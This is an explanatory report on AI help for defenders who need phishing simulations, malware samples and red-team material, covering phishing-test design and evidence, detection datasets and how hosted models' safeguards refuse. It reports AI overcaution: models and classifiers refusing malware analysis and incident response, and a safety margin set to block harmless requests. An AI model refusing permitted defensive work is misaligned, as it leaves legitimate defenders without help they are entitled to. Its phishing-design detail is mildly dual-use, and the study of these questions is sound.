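# How AI should help defenders who need realistic attack material: phishing simulations, malware samples and red-team tools

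## Why defenders need attack material

Attack material is anything a criminal would use to get into other people's computer systems or to profit from being there, such as fraudulent emails, malicious programs and tools for breaking in. Security teams use it too. They send imitation scam emails to their own colleagues, keep copies of malicious software to test their alarms, and hire people to attack their systems before criminals do. AI language models can write both emails and programs, so defenders (people protecting systems they own or have permission to protect) now ask models for this material. The companies that run the models must decide which requests to meet.

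A capability is dual use when it serves both defence and attack. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) give the example of a port scanner, a program that finds points where a network accepts connections. Security teams use it to find openings they should close, and attackers use it to look for a way in. The three work at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, and they report that requests for this sort of help come overwhelmingly from developers, students and defenders. If that is right, a model that refuses all such requests mostly refuses people with legitimate uses for the help.

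### Three kinds of material

Phishing is fraud by email, in which a message persuades the reader to click a link, open an attachment or hand over a password. Many companies run phishing simulations, in which the security awareness team sends staff a harmless imitation. An employee who clicks on a fake parcel notice, for example, lands on a page explaining what gave the message away. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes the two usual measures, the click rate (the share of recipients who clicked) and the reporting rate (the share who warned the organisation). Both are hard to interpret without knowing how hard the email was to spot, since a click rate of two per cent may only show that the message was clumsy.

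Malware samples are copies of malicious software that defenders keep for study. Analysts commonly use them to test whether a detection rule, a written pattern that makes security software raise an alert, catches a known malware family (a set of programs with a common origin). Analysts often write these rules in YARA, a pattern-matching language that *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) calls the de facto standard for the job. *Living off the Analyst* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules as human-written signatures for particular families or functions. To test a rule, the analyst runs it on samples of the family to see whether it catches them, and on many ordinary files to see whether it raises false alarms.

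One attack sample is rarely enough for writing a reliable detection rule. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) watched 60 participants, from students to working professionals, write detection rules for network traffic. Participants could try each rule against a few visible tests, some malicious and some benign, while the researchers also tested the rules on traffic the participants had never seen. The participants produced 3,146 valid rules, but struggled to write ones that worked beyond the visible tests. Prior experience made little difference to the quality of the rules. The researchers conclude that rule writers need enough labelled data, which partly explains why a detection engineer might want a model to supply more examples than the organisation has collected.

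Red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences, also need attack material. In adversary emulation, they copy the known behaviour of a real group. A retailer worried about FIN6, a gang that stole and sold payment card data, might have its red team repeat the gang's steps, from breaking in to extracting data, and note which ones set off an alert. The *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020), from the US non-profit MITRE, has ready-made plans for FIN6 and about ten other groups, along with shorter plans for single behaviours common to many attackers. MITRE describes the purpose as mimicking real attackers "in a safe and repeatable manner". Repeatability matters because defenders will want to run the same test again after fixing what they missed.

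Incident responders, who deal with break-ins as they happen or just after, seldom choose their material. They find an unfamiliar program on a server, or a log of an attacker's commands, and have to work out what the program or commands did. Their needs are closer to a detection engineer's than to a red team's, and at least one company groups them the same way. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens safeguards for vetted professionals, puts incident response, malware analysis and detection engineering in one tier, and red teaming and adversary emulation in a more restricted one.

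### Four requests that are easy to confuse

Whichever material is involved, a defender may want any of four quite different things from a model.

| Request | Phishing | Malware | Red-team work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an attack | Why do people fall for fake invoices? | How does ransomware lock files? | How does this group usually operate? |
| Analyse material the defender already holds | Is this email, which an employee reported, a fraud? | What does this strange program on our server do? | What do these commands in last night's logs mean? |
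| Produce a harmless imitation | A test email whose link opens a training page | A file that triggers the detection rule but cannot run | A script that leaves the same traces as the group's tool and does no damage |
| Produce something that works | A message and sign-in page that collect real passwords | A program that infects a machine | A tool that gains access to a live system |

Every entry in a column has the same topic, so topic is a poor guide to danger. Oathout and colleagues give the example of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for money. An explanation of ransomware and a working copy share a topic, but only the working copy can lock a hospital's files. They grade a model's answer by what the user would still have to supply. After getting an explanation, the user still has to write the code and find a target, while working code only has to be aimed. This is one way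 to measure uplift, which is what a person can do with a model's help beyond what they could do with the best alternative.

Most of the dispute concerns the bottom two rows, and the published rules of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show why. In July 2026 it listed what the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were meant to block. It classed malware reverse engineering (taking a malicious program apart to see how it works) and security awareness training as benign. It classed red teaming and penetration testing as "high-risk dual use", which it expected to block until it had better ways of giving access only to people it could trust. It completely prohibited developing, modifying or debugging malware.

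A phishing simulation is hard to place on this list because an awareness team's request for one test email could plausibly fall into any of three categories. Awareness training is benign, while phishing that delivers malware is a prohibited use. Social engineering without malware is in a group of topics outside these safeguards, though Anthropic blocks some of those topics by other means.

Safeguards often block analysis of attack material too, although this should be easier to allow because the defender already has the material and the model only helps them understand it. In *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece for the security research group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that models refuse to decode malware or explain exploits, which are methods of taking advantage of software flaws. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) supports the complaint with measurements,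 though on older models. The study gave three models from 2024 questions from students defending live systems in a sanctioned competition. Malware analysis had the second-highest refusal rate of eight kinds of defensive task.

### How a hosted model comes to refuse

Here, a refusal is any case in which a model or its safeguards decline all or part of a request. Campbell and colleagues also counted as refusals answers that redirected the user to a professional and answers too generic to act on.

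A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and customers use it over the internet. With this kind of model, a refusal can come from three places.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing credentials as an example. Training a model only to answer fully or refuse works poorly for dual-use subjects, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one may not. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its own answer rather than sort users by their presumed intent. In what OpenAI calls a safe completion, the model gives as much help as the rules permit, which may be an overview instead of instructions. This can still amount to a refusal for a defender who needs the details.

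Another is the safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Classifiers can block harmless requests or miss harmful ones, and developers choose which mistake they prefer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5, the company made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

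The margin and the range of material the classifier checks both help explain how a company can class malware analysis as benign and still block it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so content the user never typed can trigger a block. A malware sample that an analyst uploads could trigger a block because it looks malicious. On Fable 5 the analyst would normally see a notice that an older Claude model had taken over the conversation. That model might well answer the question, though it has its own safeguards.

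The last is account-level monitoring, in which the developer looks for patterns across many conversations, often after the fact, and acts against the user and not merely the message. Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and fraud. Monitoring can also change what the model will do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that accounts the company assesses as higher risk get a more cautious model, which refuses a broader range of security requests. Two people can therefore send the same request and get different answers, and they may not know why. The company also concedes that its extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work.

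Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them on their own machines, so training is the only safeguard left. The developer cannot monitor accounts or make users run a classifier, and users can remove much of the model's trained reluctance.

### The same words from both sides

All these safeguards work largely from text, and a defender's text can match an attacker's word for word. Campbell and colleagues give the example "how does this persistence mechanism work?", where persistence is how an intruder keeps a foothold on a machine. Either a responder trying to remove a foothold or a malware author trying to build one could ask this. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) observes the same ambiguity in requests to scan a private codebase for flaws, which may be legitimate testing or the first step of a breach.

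The two cases differ mostly in authorisation, which is permission from someone with authority over the systems in question. That permission sits in a contract or a manager's email. The user can mention it to the model, but a criminal can just as easily type "I am a penetration tester", and Oathout and colleagues score requests that include such a claim on what they ask for. This seems the right way to treat an unsupported claim, but it is hard on honest testers, whose claim is true. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, met this problem during a break-in in July 2026, when guardrails that "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" blocked its analysis of the attack (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

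### How real does it have to be?

A model that cannot identify who is asking may still be able to give defenders what they need in a form that is less useful to anyone else. This depends on what realism means, which here is that the material resembles a real attack in the features that matter to the defensive purpose. That often requires much less than full working capability.

In a phishing simulation, only the features a reader could notice matter. Dawkins and Jacobs rate an email's difficulty by the number of visible warning signs in it and by how well its pretext fits the recipient's job. Stealing a password affects neither. For a detection rule, only the data the rule inspects matters. The participants Teuwen and colleagues studied worked from recordings of network traffic and needed no running malware. Emulation can also use substitutes. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* lists other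 ways to produce the behaviour that a group's tools made possible, so that testers could act like the group without having to use its software.

Some defensive work requires the real capability. A team testing whether its security software can stop a malicious program while it is running needs a program that runs, and a red team that has to prove a route into the payroll system is open must usually go through it. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques on its prohibited list, such as those for evading security software, but it blocks them anyway because of the harm they can do.

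Phishing presents a different difficulty. Someone can disarm a malware sample by altering the file so that it no longer runs, but a good phishing simulation can have the same wording as a real fraud. The simulation is harmless because of where the link leads and who sends the message to whom, all of which is determined after the model has finished writing.

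## Phishing simulations and how realistic they need to be

Much of the work in a phishing simulation goes into sending the message safely and working out what the results mean.

### How a campaign runs

The security awareness team first decides whether a campaign should teach staff about a type of fraud, measure how many would fall for it, or test how quickly someone reports it. The team then chooses a template, which is the text and layout of a message with blanks for details such as the recipient's name. Many templates come from a vendor's library. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied campaigns at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre that took all ten of its messages from the library of the security company Proofpoint. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) instead wrote 31 templates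 for the subsidiaries of a European holding company, and could generate thousands of distinct emails from them.

Next, the team decides which employees get which messages, and when. UC San Diego Health sent each employee one message a month and randomly split employees into groups that could get different messages in the same month. Tóth and colleagues also used random groups, partly to make employees at neighbouring desks less likely to warn each other. The team must also set the organisation's email filters to let the messages through. At UC San Diego Health, a faulty setting sent nearly all of one group's messages into quarantine in each of two months. For a while, Microsoft's automatic scanner also followed links in the emails, which looked like employees clicking. The researchers had to clean both problems out of the data.

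The page that appears after a click is called embedded training, because the lesson comes at the moment of the mistake. The platform at UC San Diego Health recorded who viewed the message, who clicked, how long they stayed on the training page and whether they pressed the button at the end to confirm they had finished. Many platforms also log who reported the message. Some organisations go further. The holding company, for example, made people who failed complete a short course before they resumed normal work.

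Under this design, only people who click get the lesson, and in a typical month at UC San Diego Health that was about a tenth of the staff.

### What each purpose needs

A phishing simulation meant for teaching should use a tactic that criminals use on people in the recipient's job, and it should include warning signs to point out on the training page afterwards. A message without visible flaws might catch many people but leave the trainer with little to explain.

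Simulations meant to teach also need to vary their tactics. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large research university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. They coded each email by its persuasive tactics, such as urgency, authority or curiosity. They estimated that clicking on one simulation raised a person's chance of clicking on the next by about 4 percentage points when the two emails had no tactics in common, and by about 11 when they used the same tactics. People seem to be vulnerable to particular tactics more than to phishing in general, and the researchers advise varying the mix of tactics from one campaign to the next.

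To measure how well staff detect phishing, knowing how hard a message is to spot matters more than making it convincing. A team that wants to know whether staff have improved since the spring has to send an equally hard message in the autumn. Both messages can be easy, as long as the team knows they are. But to estimate how staff would cope with a skilled attacker, the team also needs to send some hard ones.

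Simulated phishing messages probably need the least realism when they test the reporting process. The message has to reach many people at once and be odd enough for some of them to notice. The test should measure whether the first report arrives before the first click, since an early report gives the security team a chance to block the message for everyone else. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) measured this at a US financial technology firm. Of the 17 templates that drew both clicks and reports, nine drew a report first. The typical lead was only about half an hour, so a security team that reads reports by hand could easily fail to act in time. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) showed that a single organisation could use staff reports as a working detection system without overloading the people who handle them.

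### Rating difficulty with the NIST Phish Scale

The NIST Phish Scale combines two scores into a difficulty rating. The first is based on the number of cues, or warning signs, in the email. Dawkins and Jacobs list 23 kinds of cue. Some are errors, such as bad spelling, and some are technical, such as a link whose visible text hides a different address. Others concern the email's appearance, its language, or common tricks such as an offer that is too good to be true. The rater counts every instance, so three spelling mistakes make three cues. A total of 1 to 8 cues counts as "few", 9 to 14 as "some" and 15 or more as "many".

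The other score, premise alignment, measures the fit with the recipient's working life. The rater gives each of five elements an even number from 0 (not applicable) to 8 (extremely applicable):

1. The message imitates a process at the recipient's workplace.
2. It is relevant to the recipient's job.
3. It fits current events, inside or outside the organisation.
4. Ignoring it seems likely to have bad consequences.
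5. Staff have had training or warnings about this sort of message.

The first four make the email harder to recognise and the last makes it easier, so the formula is:

premise alignment = (1) + (2) + (3) + (4) − (5)

The result lies between −8 and 32. A score of 10 or below is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or above is strong. The rater then looks up the combination:

| | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
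|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some cues | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many cues | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Suppose a manufacturer sends two simulations to its accounts department. One announces a prize draw at a shop nobody has heard of. It has 16 cues in all: seven spelling mistakes, two disguised links and seven others, such as a crude layout and a generic greeting. It scores 0 for process, 0 for relevance, 2 for timing and 2 for consequences. The staff have had plenty of warnings about fake prizes, so the rater subtracts 6, which gives an alignment of −2. With many cues and that alignment, the email is in the least difficult category.

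The other email is a query about an overdue supplier invoice, sent at the end of the quarter. It has five cues. It scores 8 for process, 8 for relevance, 6 for timing and 4 for consequences, less 4 for training, which gives an alignment of 22 and makes it very difficult. If the company sent the same email to its warehouse staff, the cues would not change, but the first four scores might fall to 2, 0, 2 and 2. That would reduce the alignment to 2 and make the email only moderately difficult.

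Click rates depend on the email as well as on how careful staff are. If 4 per cent of an accounts department clicked on a prize-draw email and 16 per cent on an invoice query a month later, a manager who saw only the click rates might wrongly conclude that the department had become four times as careless. Real click rates vary even more. NIST's slides on its Phish Scale give rates from 3.2 to 49.3 per cent for different emails. At UC San Diego Health, Ho and colleagues found rates from 1.8 per cent for a password notice to 30.8 per cent for a change in holiday policy. The topic was a poor guide to difficulty, since only 7.6 per cent clicked on another email about staff benefits.

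Rozema and Davis ran the first large test of the scale at a working company. Security staff rated 19 templates as easy, medium or hard before the campaign. The click rate was 7.0 per cent for easy emails, 8.7 per cent for medium ones and 15.0 per cent for hard ones.

The scale is much better at comparing emails than at predicting what any one person will do. In the same data, difficulty accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in who clicked. The scale also counts imitating a business process twice, once as a cue, which pushes the rating towards easy, and once in the alignment score, which pushes it towards hard. The alignment score itself depends on how well the rater knows the recipients' work.

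### Whether the training works

*Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists several early studies in which people who had embedded training did better days or weeks later. Most of these studies had a few hundred participants or fewer. *Phishing in Organizations* then reported on a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. Embedded training did not help, and employees who had it went on to fail more simulations than those who had none.

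The trial at UC San Diego Health is the most careful follow-up. It ran eight monthly campaigns in 2023 and randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups of just under 4,000. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups got either a page to read or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

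Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of failing a later simulation by 9.5 per cent. The effect is statistically solid but very small, with a failure rate 1.7 percentage points below the control group's. By comparison, failure rates for the easiest and hardest emails differed by 29 percentage points. The yearly security course that all staff must take made no detectable difference, as people who had just finished it failed about as often as people who were overdue. By the end of the study, 56 per cent of the staff had clicked at least once.

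One likely reason is that hardly anyone read the training. Over half of the visits to the training page lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24 per cent of the sessions. This may also explain the better results in the older laboratory studies, where volunteers had set time aside to learn. People who completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of failing a later simulation than those who started one and left. They may have been more conscientious, but completing a page of static advice brought no such benefit, which suggests that the exercise itself helped.

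The trial counted clicks at a single healthcare organisation, so it cannot show how many people would have gone on to type in a password. An error page might have made some of the control group suspicious, which would have made the training look slightly less useful than it was.

Rozema and Davis tested whether the result held elsewhere. They gave 12,049 employees either video lectures or lectures plus exercises, left 462 untrained, and then sent each person one simulated phishing email. Trained staff were slightly more likely than untrained staff to click (10.5 against 9.8 per cent) and to report the email (9.7 against 8.9 per cent), but neither difference was statistically significant.

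This is weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests. The firm had to train nearly everyone for legal reasons, which left a control group of 462 and a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way. The study could not have detected a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health. Training seemed to help with the hardest emails and do the reverse with easy ones, but with so few untrained people this may be chance. The researchers' earlier results are a reason for caution. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a poster based on about 4,000 people, attributed a 37 per cent increase in reporting to interactive training, but the full study did not confirm this.

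Embedded training does little good, and the benefit it has may come from reminding employees that phishing exists. Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, concluded that employees rarely read the material and benefit mainly from these periodic nudges. In their view, phishing is a problem of attention more than of knowledge, so forcing people through the training does not help.

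The best recent case for training comes from Tóth and colleagues, who think earlier studies failed because the training was voluntary. They followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies through 2024, and anyone who failed a simulation had to take training. The share of phishing emails that succeeded fell from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures, as one would expect if the others were learning from the programme.

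However, the researchers describe no untrained control group. Failure rates ranged from zero to 36 per cent depending on the email template, so a different mix of emails at the end of the year could account for much of the fall. The researchers also stress that about 70 per cent of the people who failed once never failed again, but most would have avoided a second failure that year even if the training had done nothing, because only about one email in 20 succeeded and nobody received more than ten.

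Hydari and colleagues show how easy it is to misread such records. In their data, people who had clicked on one simulation clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for everyone else. After adjusting for lasting differences between employees, they estimate that the earlier click and its training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They suspect that landing on a friendly page teaches some people that clicking is harmless. But everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study cannot separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

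Embedded training as organisations usually run it probably helps a little. The trials give no reason to expect that more deceptive emails would make it much more effective. Ho and colleagues suggest spending the money instead on technical protection, such as hardware login keys or password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site.

AI-written simulations have not changed this picture so far, because the published trials measured how well the messages persuade people to click. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found that fully automated messages drew as many clicks as those written by human experts. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested personalised messages on 7,700 people, and *Impact of AI Personalization on Email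 Clicks and Conversions* describes a similar test inside a professional services firm. Whether practising on such messages makes staff harder to fool is still an open question.

### Deceiving one's own staff

Employees cannot agree to each message in advance without spoiling the test, so the usual compromise is to tell them about the programme but keep the dates secret. The University of California, Santa Cruz did roughly this in its *Simulated Phishing Awareness Campaign* (2020), announcing a year of simulations and mentioning that it had already sent a first one to record a baseline.

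General notice of this kind does not make every message acceptable. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy sent its staff a simulation that promised a Christmas bonus, in a year when many people were short of money. About 500 of them clicked, according to CBS News' *GoDaddy apologizes for "insensitive" phishing email offering bonuses to employees*. Copper Courier reported that two days later the company told those who had failed the test that they would have to retake their security training. GoDaddy apologised but noted that the test mimicked real attacks.

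On Sunday 18 August 2024, the security team at UC Santa Cruz (UCSC) sent out a phishing test that falsely reported an Ebola case on campus. The student health centre corrected it the same day in UCSC's *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024), and Lookout Santa Cruz reported that officials apologised that week. ITPro's *How not to conduct cyber awareness training* (2024) reports that security experts criticised the test. In *University criticised for using Ebola outbreak lure in phishing test*, Cluley (2024) complained that the email did not tell people how to protect their accounts better, for instance with stronger passwords.

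Both organisations had a partial defence, since criminals do exploit money worries and disease. Hughey (2024), in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*, told Santa Cruz staff that the simulation copied a real incident. A programme that avoids every upsetting subject will leave out some of the attacks that staff will face.

A phishing test can be hard without being cruel. At UC San Diego Health, the two most successful simulated emails were about holiday policy and the dress code, and each caught more than a quarter of the people who received it. A team therefore doesn't need to distress staff with fake messages about a bonus or an epidemic to make a test difficult. False health alerts may also make people hesitate over the next real one. If staff need to know about bonus or epidemic scams, the team can describe them in a warning.

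Santa Cruz responded by reviewing its own procedures. The field studies used more specific rules that other organisations could adopt. Rozema and Davis agreed with the firm's management to leave out high-distress scenarios such as family emergencies. UC San Diego Health assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs. The second rule is contentious. The security chief at the university that Hydari and colleagues studied wanted stiffer penalties for people who kept clicking. The researchers' analysis gives some reason to doubt that penalties would work, because most repeat clicking came from stable differences between people, which could include having a high-pressure job.

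Some questions can be studied without deception. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) showed people messages they knew were simulated and asked which workplace details made them more believable. This is a good way to compare drafts before a campaign, but it cannot measure how many people would click on a busy afternoon, because the participants already know the messages are fake.

### What a model has to supply

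A security team with a vendor's library already has plenty of generic messages. A model is most useful for fitting a message to a particular job at a chosen level of difficulty, which a library does badly. The team might ask for an email to pharmacy staff with about a dozen cues and medium alignment, then for three more of the same difficulty that use different tactics. It needs to tell the model what the pharmacy staff do all day, but not who they are, because Dawkins and Jacobs define alignment for an audience, such as a department, and the same email can go to everyone in it.

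The notes that go with a simulated phishing email may matter more than the email itself. A model can list the cues for the training page, explain why the message was persuasive, say how to report it and turn all of this into a short interactive exercise. Hydari and colleagues compared the training pages in their 17 campaigns. After a page with none of the features they looked for, a click raised the chance of another by about 6 percentage points. That increase almost disappeared when the page addressed the emotion or mental shortcut behind the mistake and also urged people to report such emails. Marking the warning signs on the email seemed to make things slightly worse. However, the university did not assign the pages at random, and it used the emotional explanation only after emails that played on curiosity, which people were less likely to fall for twice anyway. Such pages are therefore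 worth trying, though the study is weak evidence that they would have the same effect again.

Profiles of named people are harder to justify. The simulation platform can insert a name, or a manager's name, after the model has finished writing, so the model can leave a blank. Tóth and colleagues found that people were more likely to fall for emails containing personal details, but the correlation was very weak (0.046), slightly weaker than for emails that appeared to come from inside the company. However, BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the 7,700-person trial, has a serious reason for recommending that awareness training include personalised attacks: they teach people how much a stranger can find out about them. A model can show this with an invented employee and an invented online history. Without the shock of seeing their own details, staff may learn less, but nobody has to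 compile files on real colleagues.

A phishing simulation doesn't need to collect real passwords. Ho and colleagues got all their results from clicks. To measure how many people would go on to sign in, a team can use a page that records when someone presses the sign-in button but discards what they typed.

Imitating outside companies is harder to judge, because staff do get fake notices from services they use every day. In the European trial, the most successful email imitated a project-tracking tool, although it went to only two of the 30 groups. Several others that imitated famous companies caught almost nobody, so a well-known brand does not by itself make a message hard to recognise. For most purposes, an invented supplier or an internal department is enough. If the lesson is about a particular brand, the model can leave the company's name blank in the text, and the team can add it on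 a platform that sends only to its own staff. The model never has to copy the company's sign-in page or set up a lookalike web address.

A criminal could fill in the same blanks, so none of this makes the text itself safe. But they would still have to find victims, get past email filters and build something to collect the passwords. The security team already has a staff list, controls the filters and has no use for the passwords.

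## Malware samples for building and testing detection

Defenders can do much of their work with malware without a program that runs. How much of the original malware they need depends on how their security software detects it.

### How detection works

The oldest method compares files with signatures, which are patterns from malware that analysts have already studied. In the strictest version, the software checks every unchanging part of the malicious code. *Test Files and Product Evaluation* (Harley, Myers and Willems, 2010) calls this exact identification. YARA rules are usually looser. For example, a rule for a ransomware family might match any file that contains a phrase from the ransom note and a particular sequence of instructions. The software reads the file without running it, so a test sample has to keep the bytes that the signature matches but does not have to run.

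Machine-learning classifiers also usually read files without running them. Software first turns each file into a list of measurements, called features, and the classifier learns which combinations are typical of malware. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that turns a Windows program into 2,568 numbers, which cover features such as the file's size, how random its bytes look, its digital signature and whether it contains any of 76 telling pieces of text. To train a classifier, a team needs these numbers for many malicious and many harmless files, but it needs the files themselves only if it wants to measure something new.

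Behavioural detection relies on what a program does when it runs, such as which files it changes and which computers it contacts. Security software records these events in logs, and analysts write rules to search them, often in a format called Sigma. A recording of the events is enough to write or test a rule. Defenders need a running sample only to test whether a product would stop an attack in progress. For such tests, *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016) recommends using working samples and putting their quality above their number. It comes from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security companies and testers.

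### Substitutes for working malware

Defenders can choose from a range of substitutes, listed here in roughly increasing order of danger.

| Material | What it keeps of a real attack | Does it run? | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EICAR test file | Nothing | Yes, harmlessly | Whether antivirus software is switched on |
| Extracted features | Measurements of a real file | No | Classifiers that use those measurements |
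| Disarmed sample | Nearly all the file's content | No | File rules, classifiers and new features |
| Recorded or synthetic logs | The traces an attack leaves | No | Rules and models that read logs |
| Harmless imitation | One behaviour | Yes | Whether software notices that behaviour |
| Live sample in an isolated lab | Everything | Yes | Whether a product stops known malware |
| Newly written malware | Whatever its author builds in | Yes | How a product copes with something new |

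The EICAR file, named after the European antivirus institute that published it in the 1990s, is a 68-byte program that only prints a line identifying itself. Antivirus companies have agreed to treat it as if it were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* explains that many people who ask researchers for a virus are ordinary users of antivirus software who want to check their installation or rehearse their company's response to an outbreak. EICAR compares using a real virus for this to setting fire to the office dustbin to test the smoke detector. Someone who asks an AI model for a virus to test their antivirus software probably needs this file too, and the model can recommend it without writing any code.

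The file cannot show how good a product is. Harley and colleagues point out that a product that detects it may not detect a single real virus, and they would prefer that people call the file an installation check.

Spycar, a set of harmless programs that behaved like spyware, was meant to be a more demanding test than the EICAR file. Its makers compared EICAR to the test button on a smoke detector and Spycar to a simulated fire. But security companies could write detections for Spycar itself, and a product that detected Spycar might still miss real spyware. Harley and colleagues doubt that any simulation can behave enough like malware to be useful in detection testing without being malware.

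That doubt seems justified when a tester wants to rank products, because their makers have a reason to prepare for the test. It has less force for a security team that only needs the traces of one behaviour to write a detection rule. Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) recorded some of the attack logs for *CTI-REALM* by adapting tests from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that each reproduce a single technique.

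Recorded logs contain no malicious program, but they can expose the organisation that collected them. Chakraborty and colleagues removed personal information and details of their infrastructure before using their logs. Live samples need much stricter handling. Testers keep them in an isolated laboratory, which is difficult because many security products need an internet connection to work properly.

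### Two public collections

Researchers who want to compare classifiers need a shared set of files, but releasing millions of malicious programs to the public would be reckless. Two large collections handle this problem differently.

| | SOREL-20M | EMBER2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2020 | June 2025 |
| Files described | Nearly 20 million | 3,238,315 |
| Period covered | January 2017 to April 2019 | September 2023 to December 2024 |
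| File types | Windows programs | Windows (three types), Android, Linux and PDF |
| Malware files released | 9,919,251, all disarmed | None |
| Harmless files released | None | None |

Both collections supply features and labels for every file. Harang and Rudd (2020) explain in *SOREL-20M* that the first EMBER dataset, released in 2018, contained features but no files, so nobody could use it to test new kinds of features. The security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs therefore released the malware itself in disarmed form. Disarming mainly prevents accidents, such as an analyst starting an infection by double-clicking the wrong file. The malicious code can still be studied, so the collection is more sensitive than one that contains only features.

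Harang and Rudd left the harmless files out of SOREL-20M because of possible intellectual property problems, as most ordinary software belongs to somebody. Researchers can therefore try a new feature on the dataset's malware, but they have to collect their own harmless programs to find out how often the feature would raise a false alarm.

EMBER2024 provides file features that anyone can use to train a classifier, but it doesn't include the files. It identifies each file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and comes with code that can download the originals from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. The code requires an access key from VirusTotal, so VirusTotal decides who gets the live malware.

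To label the files, Joyce and colleagues checked each one's scan results within a day of its first appearance on VirusTotal and again at least 90 days later. They counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products eventually flagged it, and as harmless if none did. They compared the two checks to build a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every product had missed at first.

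### Why samples go out of date

Malware authors keep changing their programs, so a classifier gradually loses accuracy on new files, a problem known as concept drift. Joyce and colleagues report that before EMBER2024, the newest large public dataset with both malicious and harmless software had files about six years old. Researchers still use such old samples; *Binary-30K* (2025), a dataset for studying compiled programs, includes 365 from SOREL-20M. Old samples are fine for learning how malicious programs differ from ordinary ones, but not for measuring how well a product would detect this month's attacks.

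A gap of a few months between training and test samples seems to matter little for detection. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on the first 52 weeks of EMBER2024 and tested it on the last 12. It caught 94.48 per cent of the malware at a setting that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless files.

The classifier did worse on new malware families. The researchers tested it on 2,709 files from 75 families that were missing from the training data. On a scale where 1 means finding all the malware with no false alarms, it scored 0.899, compared with about 0.997 for the whole test set. Part of that gap comes from the different mix of files. The full test had equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, while in the test on new families the harmless files outnumbered the malicious ones by more than 100 to one, so false alarms counted for much more.

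The challenge set, mixed with the same harmless files, produced an even lower score of 0.572. It had more than twice as much malware as the test on new families, which should have made a high score easier. Many of its files dated from the same weeks as the training data, so age doesn't fully explain the result. A defender with a large collection of recent malware may still have too few examples of the kind that evades detection.

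The collection is also uneven. Twelve families account for 34 per cent of the malicious files in the training and test sets, while 3,124 of the 6,787 families have five files or fewer. A team can collect more examples of a common family, but examples of rare families and new campaigns are scarce, and synthetic data might help there.

### Synthetic malware that is not a program

A defender short of samples might ask an AI model to write working variants of the few they have. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) argues that this is a poor way to get training data. Someone has to run and analyse every variant to confirm that it still works and is still malicious. Trying to produce variants that fool a detector may yield very few, or many that are nearly the same. It also requires a good detector to test them against, which a team facing a new campaign may not have. A criminal group may also change what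 its program does, and variants that differ only in how the file looks do not prepare a detector for that.

Rullo's alternative, Phantomware, never produces a file. A trained detector represents each program as a point in a mathematical space, with similar programs close together. Phantomware starts from points that represent harmless programs and moves them in the direction that distinguishes malware. It then retrains the detector with these invented points labelled as malware, concentrating on the regions where malware and harmless programs are hardest to tell apart. In Rullo's experiments, this improved detection of unseen variants from real malware families.

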